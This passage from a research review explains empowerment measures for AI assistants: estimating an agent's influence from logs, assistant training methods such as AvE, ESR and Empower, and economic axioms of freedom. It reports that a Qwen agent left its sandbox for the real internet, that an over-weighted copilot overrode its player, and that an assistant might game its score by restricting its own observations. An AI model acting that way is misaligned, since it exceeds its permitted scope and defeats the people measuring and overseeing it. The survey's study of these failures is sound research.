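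The method takes triples from the logs, each containing a text the agent saw, the action it took and a text it saw later. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and further training adjusts these numbers to help predict which texts follow which. The method estimates influence as the difference between two contrastive scores, one computed with the action and one without. It never uses the agent's goals or success as an input, although the agents in the experiments had goals, which made their behaviour varied enough to study.

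Converting text to numbers is useful because the same state can be described in many ways. A program that counts exact texts would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. When Song and colleagues had a language model rephrase the observations in two games, the typical errors were 0.30 and 0.44 bits for direct counting, and 0.05 and 0.13 bits for their method.

The games were a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between three rods. Both are simple enough that effective empowerment can be estimated directly, by counting how often each later state followed each action. The new estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the states. The estimates were lowest when immovable boxes trapped the agent in two cells, higher when there was a way out, and highest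 when the agent could push the boxes.

This is good evidence that the method can recover effective empowerment from text. It doesn't show whether the method recovers the agent's full set of options, because the direct estimates also describe only what the agent did. Effective empowerment can fall even when the options stay the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and legal moves hadn't changed, so the agents had the same options in each position but had become worse at using them.

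Song and colleagues separately computed a maximum for the games with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or discs, effective empowerment fell further below this maximum, and the agents' average reward fell too. Computing the maximum requires a simulator that can try moves the agent never made. An observer who has only a log of the agent's behavior can't do this, because the log contains only the moves the agent made.

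### Does the estimate track success?

Song and colleagues expected effective empowerment to rise with average success across many different goals, since an agent that can steer towards many states should reach more goals. They tested this on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba. They measured success by discounted reward, which is lower when an agent takes more steps to finish.

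Effective empowerment correlated with discounted reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four types of website. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, and Song and colleagues suspect that the hard part there was reasoning about prices, not getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39. The best of the simpler measures they tried, the entropy of the states visited, reached 0.16.

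Even the high correlations are based on only four models per website. On two of the three websites, o3 earned more discounted reward than GPT-4o-mini but had lower effective empowerment. The correlations also depend on how success is defined. On the forum site, o3 completed 17% of the tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but GPT-4o had 0.71 bits of effective empowerment and o3 had 0.39. GPT-4o earned more discounted reward because it finished in fewer steps.

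Influence can also be real but irrelevant to the task. In 41% of its runs on the forum site, the Qwen model left the simulation for pages on the real internet. This gave it a wide variety of later states and so a high empowerment estimate, although it did badly on its tasks.

The other test ran Qwen models of three sizes on τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. For airline requests, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. For retail requests, where the models completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, effective empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented many invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message. The mutual information was high because the models' actions determined what they saw next, but this didn't help the customer. Counting all error messages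 as one outcome would have given a measure closer to useful control.

Song and colleagues also used the estimate to look for moments when an agent gains access to something. They changed the shopping site's administration pages so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.15 bits for typing a valid password and −0.11 bits for typing an invalid one, a statistically significant difference. The negative value is an estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative. Still, the comparison suggests that a monitor could flag actions that gain access without a list of what to look for.

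GPT-4o-mini never managed to log in, although the page with the password was also available to it. Its logs therefore contain nothing about what it could have done as an administrator, and an estimate based only on those logs cannot include those options. Similarly, if a person never tries the door, their log is the same whether or not the robot would have opened it.

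## Assistants trained to preserve a person's options

An assistant that knows what a person wants can work towards it. If it doesn't know, it can try to infer the goal from the person's behaviour, or it can leave the goal open and increase the person's influence over the future, on the assumption that more influence helps with most goals. OpenAI also adopted this aim as company policy in a November 2026 statement that AI should "maximize human empowerment", but it didn't define a measure. Researchers who build such assistants need one, and they have mostly replaced channel capacity with something easier to compute.

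### Inferring the goal or leaving it open

Goal inference usually uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a person is equally likely to be heading for the kitchen or the bathroom, and people turn right 80% of the time when going to the kitchen and 20% of the time when going to the bathroom. If the person turns right, the probability of the kitchen rises from 50% to 80%, and a robot has good reason to open the kitchen door. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to whole reward functions. In an *assistance game*, the person and the machine share one reward that only the person knows, and the machine tries to maximise it while still learning about it.

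*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the main arguments for this approach. The machine takes its uncertainty about the goal into account, and it has no incentive to deceive the person, because its performance depends on what the person really wants, not on the approval they express. The paper also shows that the approach is practical in a fairly complex setting, a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps build a structure without knowing the plan in advance.

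The drawbacks are the amount of computation and the need for a model of how people respond to the machine. The models in earlier work could differ greatly from real behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reduce the computation for one class of games. Under standard inference, an action that suits every goal equally well gives the robot no information about the person's goal. But if the person chooses actions to reveal the goal, and the robot interprets them that way, even such an action can show which goal the person has. In these games, the robot learns the goal in a single step and can then plan for it.

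Inference can also fail when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. A person heading for the garden might also turn right. A robot that considers only the kitchen and the bathroom then becomes more confident about the kitchen, and its probabilities still add up to 1. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) avoid relying on a person's actual goals because those goals change and may not be identifiable from behaviour. They also reject channel capacity as the alternative.

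*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that they want B and opens only B. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not raise it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

The two approaches can also divide the work between robot and person differently. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot that knows the person's destination could carry the person there, while a robot that raises the person's influence would clear a path and let them walk. Du and colleagues see clearing the path as a way to help people without taking over, but accept that carrying is sometimes more appropriate.

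An assistant that leaves the person's goal open spends effort on options the person may never use. Two other objections are more serious. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the extra influence may be over things nobody wants, and Yang and colleagues found that it can leave a bystander worse off.

### Rewarding a spread of possible endings

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

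R = R_original + c · E_person

The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the second. In small grid worlds, they estimate E_person by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final states. In continuous worlds, where almost every final state is different, they use the variance of the final states instead.

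Variance is quick to compute, but it measures how far apart outcomes are rather than how many there are. If a person can reach only two spots, 10 metres to the left or right, with equal probability, the variance is 100 and empowerment is 1 bit. If they can instead reach all 21 whole-metre positions from one spot to the other with equal probability, the variance falls to 37, while empowerment rises to 4.39 bits. Variance also counts randomness as influence, so the random teleporter would score well. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes weak noise of the same size everywhere. For a pendulum, the measure still gave a map much like the true empowerment map, with its peak at the upright position.

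Their first test used a simulated person who moved straight towards a goal in a grid but could not push the blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the goal. The average number of steps in the table excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
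| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment from counted states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Variance | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference is the better method when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. Otherwise it often fails, because the assistant sometimes puts a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waits beside the block, so the assistant gets no further evidence and the trial runs out of time. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment would move the block away to free them, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

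The comparison somewhat understates what goal inference can do. When every cell was a candidate goal, the true goal was among the candidates, so the assistant failed because of how it interpreted the person and chose its moves. Walking up to a block and stopping is good evidence that a person wants to get past it, and an assistant with a better model of people could use it.

### Sharing the controls with real people

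In the second test, real people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The game is hard because the craft moves quickly and is difficult to steady. Du and colleagues trained a program, the *copilot*, that can replace the player's input when it predicts that another action would be much better. The copilot is not given the location of the flags, but it stores the player's last 20 inputs.

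Every copilot's reward still depended on landing at the right place, so all of them could learn to guess the destination from the player's inputs. Du and colleagues compared copilots trained on this reward alone with copilots that also received the variance bonus, at a weight of 0.001. The experiment therefore measures what the bonus adds to implicit goal inference.

The bonus helped three of the four simulated pilots. For a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the rate of successful landings rose from 8.5% to 30.7%. For a pilot that often repeated its previous action, the rate changed little, from 38.4% to 37.3%.

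Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues balanced the order so that practice wouldn't favor either copilot. Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

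The evidence that the players had more control is weaker. They rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters. The bonus can't distinguish these effects because the player and the copilot fly the same craft, and the craft's variance reflects what both can do. When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many endings possible but prevented any landing.

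### Counting another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator to try out sequences of moves. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for a measure that a helper could learn by watching. They justify their approach with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources or staying alive. Researchers usually discuss this as a danger from powerful AI, but Franzmeyer and colleagues apply it to the agent being helped. If being able to reach many states helps with most goals, a helper can support an agent whose goal it doesn't know by keeping many states within that agent's reach.

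They call the agent that receives help the *leader* and define its choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps under its current policy.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so it also takes account of how likely each state is.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice keeps the diversity term of the mutual information formula and drops the unpredictability term. In a noise-free world, it equals the effective empowerment of the leader's action sequences. With noise, it can be much higher, and like variance, it would give the random teleporter a high score.

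The helper's own movements also add variety. If the state includes both agents' positions, the helper could raise the score by moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by computing the entropy given the helper's actions, so the score counts only variety that those actions don't explain.

Immediate choice is the easiest to compute, but like effective empowerment, it can be low because the leader has few options or because the leader has already decided what to do. A leader scores low when a pursuer is close behind it, but also when it is one step away from the only apple on the grid and needs no help.

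All the leaders in the experiments were programs. In the first experiment, a leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choices. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. A helper that looked far ahead kept out of the way, but one that looked only a short way ahead could learn to block the entrance. The dead end offered few choices, so this helper protected the leader's options by keeping it from the apple.

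Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du and colleagues' method at horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at 3 steps and left the dead end clear only at 1, so no single horizon worked for both tasks. They suspect that the method's stand-in measure mixes the two agents' influence. A helper that received the leader's reward succeeded every time.

The larger experiments used immediate choice. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a partner that moved at random, which suggests that the measure tracks success in this game. A helper trained to increase the leader's immediate choice earned the leader about as much reward as a helper trained directly on the leader's reward.

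In the other, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers in a game of tag. Pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were trained to increase its immediate choice than when they shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to more frequent feedback, since immediate choice changes at every step while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. In both games, they computed immediate choice from the leader's actual policy instead of estimating it from observations. The results support immediate choice as a training signal, but they don't show that a helper could estimate it by watching an agent whose policy it doesn't know.

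### Rewarding the effect of the person's actions

*Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, keeps the link between actions and outcomes that choice leaves out. It uses effective empowerment, computed from the person's next action and a state at a random later time. The assistant maximises the discounted sum

E = Σ γᵗ I(A_h; S₊ | sₜ)

where A_h is the person's action in state sₜ and S₊ is the later state. A greedy version, which considered only the present step, did far worse.

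The method, called Empowerment via Successor Representations, estimates the mutual information as the difference between two contrastive scores, one that takes the person's action into account and one that doesn't. A *successor representation* is a learned description of where an agent is likely to end up. Training repeats three steps:

1. The assistant acts alongside the person, and the program records the states and both agents' actions.
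2. The program updates both scores from these records. Both also take the assistant's own action into account.
3. The assistant's policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the difference between the two scores as its reward.

For a person who tries to leave a room half the time, the assistant receives a reward of 1 bit if it has opened the door and zero if it has locked the door.

Myers and colleagues first tested their method on Du and colleagues' block task, with a simulated person. With two blocks, both methods eventually did equally well, though Du and colleagues' method learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method earned much more reward. On these harder versions, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and two methods that infer the goal or the reward also failed.

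The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks pass ingredients and dishes around an awkward kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human cook. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance of endings | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
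| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most informative comparison. Reward inference did about as well as random movement in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so beating it is little evidence that the new method would beat goal inference at its best. The new method also beat the random assistant in every kitchen, which is good evidence that it helps.

In one game, the assistant waited for the human cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the person's lead. Helping with the same pot makes the person's choice of pot matter more, even if filling the other pot would have finished a meal sooner.

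The assistant must observe the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error while working with them. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its score by doing so instead of by helping. They had not tried the method with real people.

### From influence to reward

These experiments show that more influence went with more reward in a few games. Myers and colleagues also tried to prove a general link. Their theorem gives

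√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the person's effective empowerment, as defined above but conditioned on the whole history so far. J is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is the constant, about 2.718. β measures how consistently the person picks good actions. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best action when β is large. Information is in nats.

The formula gives a lower bound on the average reward. For example, if β = 10 and effective empowerment is 1 nat, the average reward is at least 0.27. For a more consistent person (β = 20) with the same empowerment, the bound drops to 0.14. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the assistant that gives a person the most influence also gives them the most reward.

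It depends on four assumptions:

- The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value).
- All ways of distributing reward over the states are equally likely, so no state is more desirable than another on average.
- The person and assistant can reach every state eventually.
- The horizon is long enough, with γ close to 1.

The second assumption matters most. Real people care greatly about some differences between states and not at all about others. J is also an average over all the goals a person might have, so it can be high even when the result for their actual goal is poor. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. A child limits where they can go on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their options might obstruct a choice they had good reason to make.

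The proof first shows that, from the person's actions, an observer can learn no more about the distant future than about the person's goal. Over a long enough horizon, the direct effect of any single action fades. The action is then evidence about the future only because the person's goal shapes both what they do now and where they will spend their time later. The assistant doesn't have to infer the goal, but the proof works only because the person's actions reveal it.

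The next step limits how much the actions can reveal about the goal. If action values lie between 0 and 1, a Boltzmann-rational choice among k actions has an entropy of at least ln k − (β/e)² nats, so it can reveal at most (β/e)² nats. The proof then replaces this limit with (βJ/e)², which gives the theorem.

That replacement does not hold for Boltzmann-rational choices in general. Suppose β = 1 and a person has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each equally likely to be the better one. The person picks the better action 73% of the time, so the choice carries 0.11 nats of information about which action is better. The average value is 0.73, and at that value the tighter formula's limit is only 0.07 nats. Without a further argument about long horizons to rule out such cases, the theorem gives a reason to expect a link between influence and reward but does not guarantee one.

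### Writing the predictable part of a program

Coding assistants often help at first and then write too much. Suppose a programmer starts a loop that reads numbers from a file. The rest of the line is obvious, but what to do with the numbers isn't. If the assistant guesses that they should be added up, but the programmer wanted the largest, the programmer has to check the extra code and delete it. The assistant would have been more useful if it had finished the line and stopped.

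*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., released October 2025, presented at ICML 2026) describes a way to train assistants to preserve a person's options. The assistant writes the predictable text and leaves the next real decision to the person, who reaches it sooner.

The justification is the entropy limit on effective empowerment. Let L be the next piece of text the person would write, L₊ the text that exists later, and s the text so far. Then

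I(L; L₊ | s) = H(L | s) − H(L | L₊, s) ≤ H(L | s)

The inequality holds because the second entropy can't be negative. If the next piece of text is nearly certain, H(L | s) is close to zero, and so is the person's effective empowerment from writing it.

Ellis and colleagues estimate H(L | s) from a single example, as −log₂ of the probability a language model gives to what the person actually wrote. For training, they cut a finished program at a random point and teach the assistant to produce the longest continuation for which this estimate stays below a threshold η. This means the model must give the whole continuation a probability above 2^(−η), which is 80% when η = 0.32. Suppose the next five tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The first four together have a probability of 0.83 and all five have 0.41, so the assistant learns to write four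 tokens and stop.

The language model receives the code but not the task description, so text that is obvious only to someone who knows the task counts as a decision. Training doesn't require human ratings or trial and error with people.

A single example gives a crude estimate of entropy. If a model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if the person wrote the likely one and 3.32 bits if they wrote the other. More importantly, the inequality implies that predictable text carries little effective empowerment, but not that unpredictable text carries much. The wording of a comment, for example, is hard to guess but may affect nothing that follows. The method also does not measure how much influence the person has after the assistant stops. It leaves consequential choices to the person only to the extent that they are hard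 for a language model to predict.

### Simulated programmers and real ones

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. A language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The same model had written the 4,138 programs on which the assistant trained, so these tests involved no human text or behaviour beyond the problems.

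The table compares the share of problems solved with the new method, Empower, and with the best alternative. The alternatives were untrained assistants, some with a cap on suggestion length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
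| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six cases, though its 2-point lead in the fifth is about the size of the statistical error. The results show that stopping at a point of uncertainty works better than stopping after a set number of tokens. The published results include no run in which the simulated programmer worked alone, so they don't measure how much any of the assistants helped.

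A second score discounted each correct solution for the programmer's effort, multiplying it by 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A programmer who read 500 tokens of suggestions and wrote 100 would score 0.90 for a correct program. Empower also had the highest average on this score in every case. Acceptance rate was a less reliable measure of how much suggestions helped. With the Llama programmer and the Llama assistant, untrained suggestions of at most 10 tokens were accepted 54% of the time, compared with 32% for Empower, but led to far fewer correct programs.

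Eighteen real programmers then tried two assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B. One used Empower, and the other was the untrained model with a cap of 20 tokens. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then with each assistant, in random order, for up to 15 minutes.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
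| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Real programmers liked Empower better and kept more of what it wrote. But Empower also made fewer suggestions, which were about half as long, and people may simply prefer an assistant that interrupts less. A comparison with an assistant that made equally few and short suggestions, but stopped at arbitrary points, would show whether the results came from where Empower stopped or from how little it interrupted. The study does not report whether participants solved more problems or solved them faster.

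The study with real programmers used a different threshold from the simulations, η = 4, which participants in a pilot study had preferred. This setting allows the assistant to learn any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16, so the training text can include several real choices, such as three in a row between two equally likely tokens. The version that people liked was therefore much more likely to make choices for them than the version that did well in the simulations.

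## Whether bits of influence measure options worth having

Empowerment depends on which outcomes a person can bring about and tell apart, whether or not anyone would want them. A choice between two desserts gives a person 1 bit of empowerment, and so does a choice between a dessert and food poisoning. An assistant that raises empowerment may therefore give people influence they have no use for. Economists had the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice, and each of their solutions requires some assumption about what people want.

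### Ranking menus by size

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare sets of options by the freedom they offer. They started from three axioms, which Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, list as indifference between no-choice situations, strict monotonicity and independence. In plain terms:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
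- A choice between two options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which set offers more freedom.

Together, these axioms allow only one ranking. Tea alone and coffee alone offer equal freedom. Adding water as an option to both keeps them equal, so a choice of tea or water offers the same freedom as a choice of coffee or water. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size are equal. Two options offer more freedom than one, and adding the same options to both sets extends this to larger sets. The freedom of a set therefore depends only on the number of options in it. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle "naive".

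In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes an agent can bring about, so it gives the same ranking. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has a reason to accept empowerment in such a world. But the conclusion is hard to accept, because in Pattanaik and Xu's own example, counting treats a red car as just as valuable an addition as a train for a traveller who already has the use of a blue car. Likewise, a traveller who can take a blue car or a bus has 1 bit of empowerment, and adding either a red car or a train raises this to 1.58 bits, provided the traveller can see colours.

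Pattanaik and Xu later added a measure of how similar the options are, but someone has to supply that measure. Basteck and Lojkine instead derive similarity from preferences. They treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. The red car then counts separately only if the traveller might care about colour. In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed counting only the options that a reasonable person might choose, which rules out the food poisoning. All these methods need information that the empowerment formula does not use.

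*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) extended the axiomatic approach to situations where people interact and outcomes are uncertain. Under its axioms, a policy maker must rank institutions by the value they expect from the outcomes plus the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes, calculated for the strategies people actually use. This mutual information is a form of effective empowerment. When people fully control their outcomes, it equals the entropy of those outcomes, a measure of freedom from *The nature and measurement of freedom* (Suppes, 1996).

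Rommeswinkel's main example shows why the separate value term matters. On buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s, drivers often told black passengers to give up their seats to white passengers, although the law did not require it. Police arrested those who refused. A passenger told to move could choose between standing and jail, while one with a law-abiding driver could choose between standing and sitting. Both passengers had 1 bit of empowerment.

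Effective empowerment may not distinguish between groups of passengers either. If one group refuses to stand 1% of the time and another 99%, both have 0.08 bits. Rommeswinkel avoids comparing groups this way by measuring the freedom of the passenger's role as a whole and treating race as a matter of chance. Even then, only the value term accounts for a seat being better than a jail cell.

Counting options makes more sense when nobody knows what a person wants. Basteck and Lojkine study procedures in which people report their preferences and have no reason to lie. Each person gets their favourite outcome from a menu that depends on what the others report. One procedure always serves a person at least as well as another if, and only if, its menu always includes everything on the other's menu. If a person's preferences are a random ordering of ten outcomes, a menu of three contains their favourite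 30% of the time, and a menu of six 60%. The first result assumes that any outcome could be the person's favourite, and the percentages assume that all are equally likely to be, but neither assumption is reasonable for outcomes like jail or food poisoning.

### From attainable goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how far bits of influence can stand in for attainable goals. In their setting, a person pursues one of N possible goals for a fixed number of steps, while a robot acts without knowing which goal it is. An observer then looks at the *trajectory*, the sequence of states that occurred, and tries to infer the goal. *Goal revelation* is how many bits the trajectory provides about the goal:

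Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s)

Here G is the goal and ξ is the trajectory. With four equally likely goals, revelation is at most 2 bits. The main theorem places it between a floor B, which depends on how attainable the goals are, and empowerment:

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

The third quantity is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and E is its maximum over all the ways the person could act. The proof has three steps:

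1. Suppose no trajectory can satisfy two goals. The observer can then guess that the person wanted whatever they got. If people attain the goal they pursue 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information.
2. The goal affects the trajectory only through the person's actions. The trajectory therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the directed information from those actions.
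3. The person's actual behaviour is one of those included in the maximum, so it can't generate more directed information than the person's empowerment.

If the observer guesses wrong with probability e, the floor is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The formula applies as long as the guess is at least as good as chance. With a 90% success rate, the floor is 0.53 bits for two goals and 1.37 bits for four. When success is certain, it reaches log₂ N.

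The theorem implies that a person with less than 1.37 bits of empowerment can't have a 90% chance, on average, of attaining whichever of four mutually exclusive goals they pursue. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can attain any of these goals.

### Seven toggles and four locked rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example. A person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it and a board of seven on-off toggles. The person's goal is to be in one of the rooms. A robot can either open the rooms and freeze the board, or free the board and block the rooms. The horizon is three steps.

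With the board free, the person can flip one of the seven toggles at each step or leave them all alone. That gives 8 possibilities per step and 8³ = 512 trajectories, so the person has 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms open, they can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub. That gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore free the board and block the rooms, although this makes all four goals unattainable. If it opened the rooms, the person could attain any one of the goals with certainty.

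The result also holds under the original definition, which uses only the final reading rather than the whole trajectory. The board gives 64 possible settings, or 6 bits, and the open rooms give five possible locations, or 2.32 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the board scores higher at any horizon if it has more toggles than there are rooms, and that the gap can grow without limit. Real surroundings often resemble the board, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with everything they can affect. For example, someone cleaning a room cares whether it is clean, not where each speck of dust ends up.

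A designer could make the free board worth zero bits by leaving the toggles out of the sensor, but any choice of sensor involves a judgement about which outcomes matter.

Effective empowerment also gives the right answer here, at least at first. A person who keeps trying to enter blocked rooms has no effect on anything, so the free board scores zero. The open rooms score 2 bits if the person wants each room equally often. But if the person gives up on the rooms and starts playing with the toggles the free board can score up to 9 bits.

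### When every goal leads to the wrong outcome

Goal revelation ranks the two arrangements correctly, with 0 bits for the free board and 2 bits for the open rooms. But it has a different flaw. Suppose a vending machine sells tea and coffee, and customers want each equally often. It delivers the requested drink 90% of the time and otherwise shows an error message. An observer who sees a drink delivered knows exactly what the customer wanted, but learns nothing about it from an error message. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits.

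Suppose someone swaps the two drinks inside the machine. Customers who press the tea button get coffee 90% of the time and never get tea. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer what each customer wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the chance of attaining the goal falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that any reassignment of outcomes to equally likely goals leaves revelation unchanged, because mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels mean. This is harmless when an agent learns its own skills, since it doesn't matter whether skill 3 or skill 7 leads to the far corner, but it does matter when the labels are a person's goals.

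*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) addresses a practical version of this problem, in interfaces that translate a user's commands into a machine's actions. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, randomly permuting the keybindings leaves the mutual information between the user's commands and the next state unchanged. *First Contact* therefore also rewards mutual information between the current state and the user's command. The idea is that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, so consistent commands suggest that the interface makes sense to them. This could fail with a user who makes the same mistake every time.

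A measure of capability doesn't require that assumption, because rewiring the keys directly lowers the chance of attaining each goal. But computing it requires knowing the possible goals and how the person would pursue them. The vending-machine result depends on customers continuing to press the same button. Once they notice the swap, they can press the other one, and their chance of getting the right drink returns to 90%. The swap doesn't change empowerment either, because empowerment describes what people could do after learning the new layout. That is a reasonable measure if they can learn the layout by buying one cup of coffee, but less so if learning takes much longer, as it would if somebody had moved every key on a keyboard.

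Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that an observer can estimate from logs, even when one trajectory can satisfy several goals:

Rev(s) ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

P is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and Q is how often the same trajectories would satisfy a goal picked at random. If P is 80% and Q is 20%, revelation is at least 1.2 bits. If P is zero and Q is still 20%, this lower bound is 0.32 bits, although nobody attains their goal. A monitor must therefore also check that P is greater than Q, which requires records of which goal people were pursuing and whether they attained it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the lower bound only for monitoring, because rewarding a system based on it would corrupt the measurement.

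### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and swapped drinks examples were designed to make the measures disagree. To compare the measures in more typical cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions, each of which leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their current goal.

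On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one 2% of the time, so this agreement is far above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. Many of the disagreements were also small. The state with the highest revelation was, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

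The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation was weaker in larger environments, falling from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

The simulation leaves out both causes of failure, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. It has no irrelevant outcomes like the toggles, and no goal leads to the wrong outcome. It therefore suggests that empowerment is a fairly good guide when everything a person can influence matters to them. It can't show how often that is true in real homes or offices.

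### Counting goals instead of outcomes

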